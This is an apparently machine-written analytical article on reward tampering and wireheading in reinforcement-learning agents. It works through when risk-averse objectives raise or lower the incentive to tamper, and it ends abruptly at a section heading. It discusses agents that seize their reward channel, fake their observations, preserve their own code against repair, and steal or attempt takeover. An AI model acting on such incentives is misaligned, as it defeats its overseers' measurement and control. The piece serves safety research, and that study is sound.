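# Reward Tampering and Wireheading under Risk-Averse Objectives

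## Reward channels, tampering and risk-averse objectives

Reward tampering is an artificial agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, the number its designers use to measure its performance. Wireheading is an older, looser name for much the same thing. The standard analyses assume an agent that maximizes only its average expected reward. Engineers also build agents with risk-averse objectives, which rank a sure result above a gamble with the same average. Such an agent may have an additional reason to tamper, because a reward it controls could be steady as well as high.

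### Reinforcement learning and its two rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains agents, which are programs that choose actions, by rewarding what they do. The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent sees the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and a reward function assigns the new state a number, the reward. A run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, $G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m$. Some models shrink later rewards by a discount factor. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a standard RL agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}[G]$.

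In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use a running example in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. Everitt and colleagues drop the usual assumption that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. They distinguish the intended reward, which tracks the task the designers want done, from the observed reward, which the reward process actually delivers to the agent. At step $t$, the intended reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$ and the observed reward is $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state, $\Theta_*$ is the scoring rule the designers have in mind and $\Theta_t$ is the rule in use at that step. The agent optimises the observed reward because it receives no other.

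An agent's reward comes from an implemented reward function, typically a program on a nearby computer. The function receives data from sensors or another source, and the user often has a way to correct it. If the agent acts in the same world as these components, it may be able to access some of them.

### Tampering and gaming

Reward function tampering means changing the implemented reward function, or the feedback that trains it. For example, a household robot that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might work out how to write its own update and replace the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Designers expect the implemented function to match the intended one under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code and the user's feedback alone. Everitt and colleagues define tampering as influencing the function by making one of those conditions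 fail. In their grid version, two special tiles set the score for rocks and the score for diamonds, and each score flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The function initially rewards rocks, which is wrong, and a visit to the user would correct it. The plan with the highest observed return is to set both scores to +1 and then collect everything.

In input tampering, an agent feeds its reward function false information without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at the destination, and stop driving. The code that scores arrival still works as written, but the position it receives is wrong. Some changes to the input are harmless, since a robot also changes its camera image when it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only when it moves the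 relation between the facts and the input outside its intended range.

Both kinds of tampering differ from gaming a badly written reward. In the standard example, repeated by Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, an agent meant to win a boat race circles one spot to collect a stray bonus and never reaches the finishing line. The designers attached points to the wrong thing, and the agent alters neither the scoring program nor the program's inputs. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a variety of gaming in which the agent fools the reward function. But the remedies differ. Gaming calls for a better-specified reward, whereas preventing tampering requires an architecture in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal, as Africa and Ting (2026) point out in *Does Self-Evaluation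 Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats pressed a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of the brain. Writers on AI have stretched the analogy to different lengths:

- Everitt and colleagues mention it as a name for direct interference with the reward function's code or output, and list tampering with the user's feedback separately.
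- Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, applies it to the "delusion box", a device with which an agent manipulates its own observations. That is input tampering.
- Majha and colleagues go furthest, and include corruption of the reward signal, the reward function, the observations and even the agent's stored beliefs.
- Africa and Ting use it for any manipulation of the measurement process, and treat it as a subset of "reward hacking", their wider term for exploiting flaws in a reward.

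A claim that some design "prevents wireheading" can therefore mean several things, and the two narrower terms are safer wherever the difference matters.

### Four risk-averse objectives

Expected return does not measure how widely returns vary around their average. *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, gives this as the reason for risk-sensitive control, which replaces the average with a measure that depends on the whole distribution of returns.

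Two quantities measure risk aversion. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure return that an agent values as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's mean return minus its certainty equivalent. It is the average return the agent would give up to avoid the uncertainty. A risk-neutral agent has a risk premium of zero.

The table applies four common objectives to one gamble, a fair coin flip that returns either 0 or 100, with a mean of 50. The values were calculated for illustration and do not come from a published source.

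| Objective | Formula | In one line | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave utility of return | $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$ | Each extra unit of return counts for less than the one before | 25, with $u(G)=\sqrt{G}$ | 25 |
| Mean minus variance | $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$ | Spread carries a fixed price | 37.5, with $\lambda = 0.005$ | 12.5 |
| CARA, or the entropic objective | $-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{-\alpha G}]$ | Utility is exponential, with a constant degree of caution | 38.0, with $\alpha = 0.01$ | 12.0 |
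| CVaR | $\frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} q_G(p)\,dp$ | Only the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes counts | 33.3, with $\tau = 0.75$ | 16.7 |

Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) uses the utility function $u(G) = 1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, and the table gives its certainty equivalent. According to *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026), positive values of the parameter give risk aversion, negative values give risk seeking, and the certainty equivalent approaches the mean as the parameter approaches zero.

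The premium stays constant because adding a fixed amount $c$ to every outcome multiplies the expectation by $e^{-\alpha c}$, which raises the certainty equivalent by exactly $c$. Other concave utilities lack this property. An agent with square-root utility values the coin flip at 25 when it starts with nothing, but at about 49.4 when it already has 1,000 units. In RL, an agent halfway through an episode has usually collected some reward already, so under most concave utilities its caution will change as the total grows.

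For small gambles, the CARA value is close to the mean minus $\alpha/2$ times the variance, so the second and third rows of the table nearly agree. They can differ widely for large gambles, and *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) describes the lack of a direct interpretation of the parameter in terms of variance as a practical weakness of exponential utility. Penalising variance can also make an agent reject a gamble that cannot lose. With the same $\lambda$ of 0.005, a free ticket that pays 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing scores $10 - 49.5 = -39.5$, so the agent would turn it down. The utility function that *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists for this objective flattens out beyond its peak, so more return never lowers utility.

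CVaR, conditional value at risk, is the average return over the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes (in the formula, $q_G(p)$ is the return at quantile $p$). It depends only on this lower tail, unlike a variance penalty, which depends on the overall spread. With $\tau = 0.5$, a CVaR agent values the coin flip at 0, even if the prize is a million.

### Three things to be risk-averse about

A formula for risk aversion has to be applied to some quantity. The literature near this topic contains at least three candidates, and they lead to different conclusions about tampering.

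An agent can be risk-averse about its observed return. If that is all it cares about, it has no reason to care where the reward comes from. When tampering would make the reward high and steady, its risk aversion gives it a reason to tamper.

Risk aversion can also apply to the agent's resources, such as money and computing power. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to be risk-averse in this sense, so that they would take 40 dollars for sure over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The aim is for a misaligned system to prefer modest pay to the gamble of trying to seize power. With CARA utility and $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar, utility can never exceed 1, so a takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5, no matter how large the prize. A 51% chance of being paid 394 dollars is worth $0.51 \times (1 - e^{-3.94})$, or about 0.5001, so the system cooperates.

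Even when an agent is risk-averse over resources, whether this discourages stealing depends on how risk-averse it is. *Risk-Averse AIs* warns that an overly cautious system would rather steal 10 dollars with 99% certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of 394 dollars. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) builds test questions around the same danger. In one, cooperating pays 749 dollars with probability 82% and otherwise nothing. The option labeled "steal" in the answer key pays something with probability 86%, including a 6% chance of only 10.50 dollars. An agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ cooperates. An agent ten times as cautious steals, because it values almost any payment nearly as much as a large one, so it prefers the higher chance of being paid. A risk-neutral agent also steals, because stealing has a much higher average payment, about 1,670 dollars against 614.

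These results do not carry over directly to reward. *Risk-Averse AIs* distinguishes real resources, such as money, from "points", a score that the developers control, and observed reward is more like points. The paper advises against relying on risk aversion in points, because a system might also care about something else and be close to risk-neutral in the resources that help it achieve that.

The remaining candidate is what the reward means. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn its goal from the rewards it receives. A large reward may mean that something in the world pleased the designers, or the goal may be the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute the second reading. They list risk aversion among the proposed remedies but have concerns about all of them. The idea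 behind risk aversion is that a tampered reward is worthless if the reward refers to the world, so an agent that guards against the worst plausible reading (called pessimism) has a reason to leave the channel alone.

So risk aversion can make some agents tamper more and others tamper less. The argument below is about agents that are averse to risk in their observed return.

### The argument

1. Honest work gives the agent an uncertain observed return.
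2. Tampering gives it a near-certain return, at or close to the maximum.
3. A risk-averse agent pays for certainty: it will accept a lower average return in exchange for less risk.
4. So risk aversion adds to the agent's incentive to tamper.

A risk-neutral agent may already have ample reason to tamper, because tampering gives a higher average reward. The claim is that risk aversion adds to this incentive, so a risk-averse agent would give up more for the opportunity to tamper than a risk-neutral agent facing the same options. The extra incentive is the difference between the amounts the two agents would give up.

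Published work mostly assumes the claim about tampered returns. Africa and Ting use rewards between 0 and 1 and assume that a wireheading action is always available and has an expected observed reward of exactly 1, while honest actions average at most some $r_{\text{task}}$ below 1. They prove that tampering then beats any honest action by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. Their proof concerns a risk-neutral agent and uses only averages. But because rewards cannot exceed 1, an average of 1 requires a reward of 1 every time, so they also assume that the tampered reward is certain. They limit the average honest reward but don't specify its variability, so the claim that honest rewards are uncertain needs separate support. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly describes the tampered return as maximal rewards until the end of time, provided the agent first gains enough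 power to tamper safely and to keep people from switching it off.

A risk-averse agent gives up some expected reward for certainty almost by definition, since that is what a positive risk premium means. Nobody appears to have published the four steps together. The closest remark is a conjecture by Africa and Ting, who trained language models that graded their own work and found the most inflated grades on ambiguous tasks. They suggest that ambiguity makes the "sure-thing payoff" of manipulation more attractive. But they explain this by saying that the models expect less reward from honest work on such tasks, which would tempt a risk-neutral agent just as much.

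## When risk aversion makes tampering more attractive

Risk aversion does not always add to the incentive to tamper, even though a risk-averse agent will accept a lower expected reward for certainty. Sometimes it makes no difference to the choice, and it can discourage tampering when the attempt is itself risky. A single example, used throughout, shows when each case applies. Its figures are illustrative calculations, not published results.

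### When tampering is free and certain

Suppose honest work gives an observed return of either 100 or 20, with equal probability, and 100 is the most the reward process can deliver. If tampering has no downside and gives the agent 100 for certain, the agent never does worse by tampering than by working honestly, and half the time it does better. Tampering then has first-order stochastic dominance over honest work, which means it is at least as likely to reach any target return. An agent with an increasing utility function prefers the dominant option, as *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* (2016) notes. This holds however the function curves, so risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents all tamper.

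Much of the published case for worrying about tampering concerns situations close to this one. Everitt and colleagues' argument requires only that the agent seeks reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that an agent could earn so much more reward after a takeover than before it that it might pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. This argument does not depend on the agent's attitude to risk.

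Risk attitude can change the choice only if tampering costs something, might fail, or pays less than the maximum.

### How much risk aversion adds

Suppose honest work returns 100 or 20 with equal probability, while tampering guarantees 100 but requires the agent to give up some return first. For example, the agent might receive no reward while it travels to the computer that calculates its reward. A risk-neutral agent values honest work at its mean, 60, so it will give up as much as 40 to tamper. An agent whose utility is the square root of its return gets an average utility of $(10 + 4.472)/2 = 7.236$ from honest work, the same as from a certain return of $7.236^2 = 52.4$, so it will give up as much as 47.6. If tampering requires giving up 45, only the risk-averse agent tampers.

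Risk aversion can also make tampering more attractive when tampering carries no penalty but yields less reward on average than honest work. Suppose the agent can't set its reward to the maximum and can only jam the signal, which fixes its return at 55. The risk-neutral agent works honestly for an average of 60, while the risk-averse agent jams the signal because it prefers a certain 55 to an uncertain return that averages 60.

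To put this generally, let $H$ be the honest return and $T$ the tampered return, before any cost. Write $\mathrm{CE}$ for the certainty equivalent and $\pi$ for the risk premium, so that $\mathrm{CE}(H) = \mathbb{E}[H] - \pi_H$, and likewise for $T$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}(T) - \mathrm{CE}(H) = \big(\mathbb{E}[T] - \mathbb{E}[H]\big) + \big(\pi_H - \pi_T\big).$$

The first bracket is the value of tampering to a risk-neutral agent. The second is the extra incentive from risk aversion, which equals the risk premium of honest work minus that of tampering. In the example, the reward from tampering is certain, so $\pi_T = 0$ and the extra incentive is the full risk premium of honest work, 7.6. If tampering is the riskier option, the extra incentive is negative.

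The formula gives the exact difference in acceptable cost when the tampered return is certain. For CARA, CVaR and mean-variance agents, it is also exact when that return is uncertain, because subtracting a fixed cost from every outcome of a gamble lowers their valuation of it by exactly that cost. A square-root agent becomes more cautious as its return shrinks, so when the tampered return is uncertain, the formula compares the agent's valuations of the two options and only approximates the cost it would accept.

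Certain tampering works like full insurance against honest work going badly. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008), a study of spending on computer security, gives the equation for the amount $m$ that an agent with wealth $w$ would pay to escape a loss $\ell$ that has probability $p$:

$$p\,u(w-\ell) + (1-p)\,u(w) = u(w-m).$$

Setting $w = 100$, $\ell = 80$ and $p = 0.5$ gives the tampering example, so $m$ is again 47.6. The average loss makes up 40 of this, which even a risk-neutral agent would give up to avoid the risk. The remaining 7.6 is the extra amount a risk-averse agent would give up to remove the uncertainty.

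There is a limit to how much risk aversion can add. An agent that prefers more reward to less never values honest work below its worst outcome, since it is sure of getting at least that. With certain tampering, therefore,

$$\pi_H - \pi_T = \mathbb{E}[H] - \mathrm{CE}(H) \le \mathbb{E}[H] - \min H.$$

In the example, the limit is $60 - 20 = 40$. A CVaR agent that considers only the worst 10% of outcomes reaches this limit. It values honest work at 20 and would give up as much as 80 to get a certain 100, twice as much as the risk-neutral agent would.

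This limit does not depend on the size of the tampered reward. If the agent could force its reward up to 1,000, the risk-neutral agent would give up 940 units of reward to do so and the square-root agent 947.6, a difference that would hardly matter. Risk aversion is most likely to change the agent's choice when tampering is only slightly better or slightly worse than honest work. It adds proportionally least to the incentive to tamper in the scenarios that worry writers most, where an agent gives itself enormous rewards.

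The length of the run can matter as well, depending on the utility function. Suppose the agent faces 100 independent copies of the honest task, and tampering would give it 100 on each. Tampering then brings an average gain of 4,000. For the square-root agent, the extra incentive over the whole run is only about 6.7, because good and bad results largely even out and the agent grows less cautious as its total rises. A CARA agent with $\alpha = 0.01$ has almost the same premium on a single task, 7.8, but its premiums add up, and over 100 tasks they come to 780. (Whether a tampered reward would stay secure for that long is a separate question.)

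*Risk-Averse AIs* counts this steadiness among the advantages of CARA when the agent is averse to risk in money, because an agent that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes the whole set. When the aversion is to risk in observed reward, the same property keeps the extra incentive to tamper from fading over a long run. One mitigating feature is that background risk does not affect CARA choices. The extra incentive therefore comes only from noise that tampering would remove, and not from noise that affects honest and tampered returns equally and is independent of both.

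### When tampering can fail

So far, tampering has always worked. In practice an exploit might not do what the agent expects, or someone might notice and shut the agent down. Let an attempt succeed with probability $p$ and pay 100, and otherwise pay $f$. The agent tampers when $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u(H)] - u(f)}{u(100) - u(f)}.$$

For a risk-neutral agent, $u$ is the return. The table gives the success probability that each agent requires. The CVaR column comes from directly comparing the averages of the worst 10% of outcomes, not from this formula.

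| Return if tampering fails | Risk-neutral | Square-root utility | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | Any |

When a failed attempt yields nothing, the risk-averse agents are less inclined to tamper. An attempt that succeeds 70% of the time has a mean of 70, so the risk-neutral agent takes it. The square-root agent values it at $(0.7 \times 10)^2 = 49$, less than the 52.4 it gets from honest work, and declines. The premium is 21 on tampering and 7.6 on honest work, so the extra incentive to tamper is about −13.4.

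When failed tampering yields 20, honest work and tampering have the same two possible outcomes, so every agent that values the better outcome more prefers the option more likely to produce it. The CVaR agent is a partial exception. It is indifferent until the chance of failure falls below 10%, because until then failures make up all of the worst 10% of outcomes, the only ones it considers. When failed tampering yields 30, the order reverses and the risk-averse agents are easier to tempt. The CVaR agent would tamper even if it were sure to fail, since it values honest work at only 20.

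Risk aversion discourages tampering if a failed attempt leaves the agent worse off than a bad day of honest work, and encourages it if the agent ends up better off. This holds for any concave utility function, not just the square root. At the success probability where a risk-neutral agent is indifferent, the two options have the same mean, and a risk-averse agent prefers the one with the narrower spread. If failure yields less than 20, the outcomes of tampering are more spread out than those of honest work, so the agent prefers honest work. If failure yields more than 20, honest work has the wider spread, so the agent prefers tampering.

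The rule assumes that successful tampering yields the same reward as the best honest outcome. If tampering yields more, risk aversion tends to favour honesty, because a risk-averse agent values the additional reward less. If success yielded 400 and failure 20, the risk-neutral agent would need a success probability of only 0.11 to prefer tampering, while the square-root agent would need 0.18.

It also assumes that the agent must choose between tampering and honest work. If the agent can try to tamper, lose nothing by failing, and then return to honest work, trying dominates honest work alone, however small the chance of success. Every agent that prefers more reward will then try, so risk attitude again makes no difference.

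Economists who study accident prevention have found a similar ambiguity. They distinguish self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) credits Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1985) with showing that greater risk aversion has a more robust effect on self-insurance than on self-protection. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) describes conditions under which a risk-averse decision maker declines to spend more on self-protection even though it would raise average final wealth. The decision maker pays for protection whether or not it works, so spending more makes the worst outcome worse.

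Some tampering has the same structure. Suppose an agent can give up a fixed amount of reward, whatever the outcome, to raise its chance of receiving 100 instead of 20 from 0.5 to 0.6. The risk-neutral agent will give up to 8. The square-root agent will give up only 6.9, because if the attempt fails, the sacrifice reduces an already low reward. Tampering that puts a floor under the reward is more like self-insurance. If the agent can raise the low outcome from 20 to 50 without changing the odds, the risk-neutral agent will give up to 15 and the square-root agent up to 19.7. A risk-averse agent will therefore give up more than a risk-neutral agent for a higher floor but may give up less for better odds, so asking whether tampering would make the reward "more certain" is not enough to determine how attractive it is.

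A better chance of success can be worth nothing or a great deal to the CVaR agent. Suppose again that failure yields 20. Raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the agent's valuation at 20, so the improvement is worth nothing to it. Raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.99 lifts its valuation to 92, a gain of 72, compared with 39.2 for the risk-neutral agent. The valuation rises only once the failure rate drops below the fraction of worst outcomes the agent considers. Chong, who calls the measure Tail Value-at-Risk, splits the analysis of losses at a similar threshold. Below it, the chance of a loss and its size both enter the agent's objective and interact, which makes the choice between the two kinds of prevention hard to solve. An agent with this objective might leave its reward channel alone while tampering was unreliable, then become very keen to tamper once the failure rate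 fell below the threshold.

### Objectives that can prefer less reward

The dominance point and the limit on the extra incentive both assume an agent that prefers more reward to less. A mean-variance objective does not guarantee this, as the rejected free ticket showed, and *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) makes the same point about investors. The word "monotonicity" can obscure the problem because it does not always mean preferring more to less. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018), it names one of the three properties that characterize mean-variance preferences. That property requires the decision maker to prefer gambles with less spread around their mean, but does not require a preference for higher returns.

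The objective can err in either direction on tampering. Honest work in the example has a variance of 1,600, so with a penalty of $\lambda = 0.05$ per unit of variance, it scores $60 - 80 = -20$. A jammed signal that fixed the return at 10 would score 10, so the agent would jam it, even though honest work never returns less than 20. The extra incentive to tamper is 80, twice the limit for agents that prefer higher returns to lower ones.

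With a smaller penalty, $\lambda = 0.005$, the agent can refuse tampering that would benefit it. Suppose tampering yields a reward of 100 or 1,000 with equal probability. Its worst result then equals the best possible result of honest work. But the variance is 202,500, so tampering scores $550 - 1{,}012.5 = -462.5$ against 52 for honest work, and the agent works honestly. This is little reassurance for designers, because the agent would still tamper if it could hold the reward at 100.

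A standard repair is the monotone mean-variance objective, which lets the agent disregard part of a return when doing so improves the score. A windfall then no longer counts against the option that offers it. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the agent treats the 1,000 as 300, so tampering scores 150 and the agent accepts it. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the agent treats the honest 100 as 40, so honest work scores 25 and the agent no longer wants the signal fixed at 10. The repair is incomplete, however. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) shows that the repaired objective can give two prospects the same score even when one is sometimes better and never worse. Here, a tampered reward of 100 or 1,000 would score the same as one of 100 or 300.

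Designers can also apply a variance penalty to the reward at each step instead of to the total. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) did this in a small grid world in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*. The agent lost 1 point for each ordinary step, gained 35 for reaching the goal, and lost 35 for entering a trap. A run lasted at most 35 steps, and 8% of moves were random. With a low penalty, the best policy took the shortest safe-looking route to the goal, but with a high penalty it headed straight for a trap. Cacciamani and colleagues think this is reasonable by the agent's own standards, because an agent that stayed well away from the traps would usually wander until time ran out and lose 35 points anyway. But an agent that heads for a trap gives up the chance of reaching the goal in return for a predictable loss. Such an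 agent could find a steady tampered signal attractive even if it was very low.

Some per-step penalties can encourage tampering even when the honest return carries no risk, contrary to the first premise. An earlier version of the penalty, which Cacciamani and colleagues attribute to Bisi and colleagues (2020), compares every reward with a single average for the whole run, so it penalizes rewards that vary over time even when they are perfectly predictable. Suppose honest work yields rewards of 0, 0, 0 and then 100 with certainty. The average is 25, and the squared differences from it sum to 7,500. With a penalty coefficient of 0.005, honest work scores $100 - 37.5 = 62.5$. A tampered signal of 20 on every step would score 80, so the agent would tamper and accept a lower total. Cacciamani and colleagues fix the problem by giving each step its own target, which removes the penalty on any sequence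 of rewards that is known in advance.

### Stealing ten dollars

The closest published parallel to these calculations is the choice in *Risk-Averse AIs* between a 99% chance of stealing $10 and a 51% chance of earning $394. The table shows what each option is worth to three agents, assuming an agent ends up with nothing if it is not paid or the theft fails.

| Agent | Value of stealing | Value of cooperating | Choice |
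|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $9.90 | $200.94 | Cooperate |
| CARA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | $9.89 | $69.33 | Cooperate |
| CARA, $\alpha = 0.1$ | $9.83 | $7.13 | Steal |

The agent switches from cooperating to stealing at about $\alpha = 0.072$, but risk aversion adds to the incentive to steal well below that value. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the extra incentive is already 131.6 dollars, less than cooperation's average advantage of 191 dollars, so the agent still cooperates. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the extra incentive is 193.7 dollars, just enough to make the agent steal despite the lower average payoff.

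*Risk-Averse AIs* points out that caution makes an AI more inclined to take small, almost certain amounts and less inclined to attempt a takeover, where the prize is huge and the chance of failure substantial. Risk aversion probably affects tampering in a similar way. It should discourage an agent from tampering if the agent would first have to overpower its operators, because it would risk being shut down, which is likely to be worse for it than a bad result from honest work. It should encourage a minor exploit that reliably secures a mediocre reward, and such an exploit may be harder to notice.

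*Risk-Averse AIs* also considers whether an AI might take over to reduce variance, which is similar to the argument about tampering. Suppose the AI cares about the number of paperclips in the world. Even if its developers pay it reliably, the long-run effects of spending the money are unpredictable, and a successful takeover would leave it less exposed to that uncertainty. The paper concludes that this is an extremely small point in favor of rebelling, and that slightly higher pay would outweigh it.

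Higher rewards for honest work would also reduce the incentive to tamper, especially if the increase came in the bad outcomes. If the designers raised the lower return in the example from 20 to 60, the average gain from risk-free tampering would fall from 40 to 20, and the square-root agent's extra incentive would fall from 7.6 to about 1.3.

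## How certain a tampered reward would be

The argument's second premise is that the return from tampering is both near-certain and at or close to the maximum. One can be true without the other, since a tampered reward might be enormous but short-lived, or modest but permanent.

### How high the reward could go

Models of tampering usually limit reward to a fixed range, most often 0 to 1. Honest work can then come close to the maximum. If it averages 0.9 per step, tampering can add at most 0.1 per step. If reward has no limit, or a very high one, tampering can be worth far more than any task.

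*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates tampering with a very high limit on reward. The agent approximates AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and searches a grid for a reward dispenser. In the thesis's standard grid, the dispenser gives a reward 75% of the time. One extra tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every later reward is about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally until the tile is within that range, then goes straight to it and stops pursuing the task.

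A risk-neutral agent hardly needs certainty when rewards are this large. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a single such reward has a mean of 10,000. An agent with square-root utility values the same gamble as much as a certain reward of 0.00000001. For a risk-averse agent, then, a huge reward does little to make up for a small chance of getting it, and the claim that the reward is nearly certain matters more than the claim about its size.

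The size of the reward also depends on what the agent tampers with. Majha and colleagues distinguish six targets.

| Target | What the agent does | Reward it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrites the number it receives | The maximum possible |
| Reward function | Rewrites the scoring rule so that every state gets the top score | The maximum possible |
| Observation signal | Replaces the readings that the rule scores | The existing rule's score for the best observation |
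| Observation mapping | Alters the process that turns states into readings | The same |
| Belief | Edits its stored belief about the world | The existing rule's score for the best belief |
| Belief update | Rewrites the routine that interprets evidence | The same |

An agent that falsifies its observations or beliefs does not change the scoring rule, so its reward cannot exceed what the rule gives for the best possible report.

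The last two rows concern Hibbard's proposed remedy, which bases utility on the agent's model of the world so that a cleaning robot would gain nothing by closing its eyes to the dirt. Majha and colleagues reply that the robot might edit the memory that holds its beliefs. They leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs strictly by probability theory would have any reason to edit that memory.

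The simulations covered the first four kinds of tampering, on grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently tampered, while weaker ones sometimes failed to. When the special tile altered observations, the agent saw dispensers everywhere that paid out every time, whereas the real one paid out only with a set probability. Tampering therefore removed the noise in the reward as well as raising its average, as the premise requires. But nothing in these grids could reverse the change, so the simulations do not test whether a tampered reward would last.

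### Tampering without going blind

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examine what happens when something can go wrong afterwards. They give an agent a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and its environment. With each action the agent sends the box a program, and the program can rewrite whatever the environment sends back. (The reference entry *Delusion Box* credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with a similar, earlier argument about AIXI.) Ring and Orseau consider four idealized agents:

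- The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent wants its observations to match a goal as soon as possible, so it has the box display the goal as achieved.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it has the box produce something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of its environment as possible. It does not use the box consistently, because the output of its own program tells it nothing about the world outside.

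The reinforcement-learning agent does not have to be sure that the box exists. If honest work has an expected reward of $\bar r$, a risk-neutral agent will use the box once it assigns a probability above $1/(2-\bar r)$ to the box existing, which is about 71% for $\bar r = 0.6$. The agent might use the box at a lower probability, because this bound assumes that honest work earns the full reward of 1 if there is no box.

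Reward is a separate part of the reinforcement-learning agent's observation, so the agent can fake it and still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose accurate information about their environment. This is no disadvantage as long as nothing can harm them.

Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by placing their code in the environment, where something could overwrite it. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always receives zero reward. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code, because the box guarantees full reward as long as the code survives. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, since it needs false observations to score and accurate ones to stay safe. Ring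 and Orseau think it might first reach a safe state by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box, or it might pursue the goal honestly unless that were dangerous.

Hibbard illustrates the general danger of a false picture of the world with an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Similarly, an agent that has replaced all its observations could not see someone coming to repair the channel. The premise is therefore more plausible for an agent that overwrites only its reward, though even that agent has to keep its reward safe at every step.

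### A hundred steps

A reward can be almost certain at each step while the return over the whole episode remains very uncertain. Suppose tampering pays 1 per step, but at the start of each step there is a 1% chance that someone repairs the channel for good, after which the agent gets nothing. Honest work pays 1 with probability 0.6 at each step, independently of the other steps, and otherwise 0. (This example and the calculations based on it are illustrative, not published results.)

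Over 100 steps, tampering returns about 62.8 on average, and honest work returns 60. The standard deviation is about 36 for tampering and 4.9 for honest work.

Honest work involves luck on 100 separate steps, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. The return from tampering depends on a single event, because one repair ends all later rewards. There is a 37% chance that tampering lasts all 100 steps, and almost a 10% chance that it ends within the first ten. The return falls below 45 about 36% of the time with tampering, compared with less than 0.1% of the time with honest work.

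The total reward has a variance of 1,303 for tampering and 24 for honest work, but looking at one step at a time hides this difference. The variances of the 100 separate rewards add up to 20.1 for tampering and 24 for honest work, which makes tampering look slightly safer. The variance of a total also depends on how its parts rise and fall together. Honest rewards are independent, so this adds nothing to their total. Tampered rewards stop together, which adds about 1,283.

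The table gives the certainty equivalent of each option.

| Objective | Tampering | Honest work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 62.8 | 60.0 | Tamper |
| Square-root utility | 55.0 | 59.9 | Work honestly |
| Mean minus variance, $\lambda = 0.005$ | 56.2 | 59.9 | Work honestly |
| CARA, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 56.1 | 59.9 | Work honestly |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 4.7 | 51.3 | Work honestly |

Only the risk-neutral agent tampers. For the square-root agent, the risk premium is 7.7 on tampering and 0.1 on honest work, so risk aversion reduces the incentive to tamper by 7.6.

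An agent that penalizes the variance of each step's reward separately, like the one Cacciamani and colleagues trained, would instead tamper however large the penalty. It ignores that tampered rewards all stop together, and by its measure tampering has both the higher average reward and the lower variance.

The result also depends on luck at honest work being independent from step to step. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that the task is feasible, in which case honest work gives a reward of 1 at every step, and that otherwise it gives 0 at every step. The mean return is still 60, but the return is now either 100 or 0, with a standard deviation of 49. The square-root agent values honest work at 36, the CARA agent at 47.7 and the CVaR agent at 0. All three now prefer to tamper. Risk aversion therefore favours tampering here only when bad luck at honest work persists across steps,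 not whenever honest rewards are noisy.

### Securing the channel

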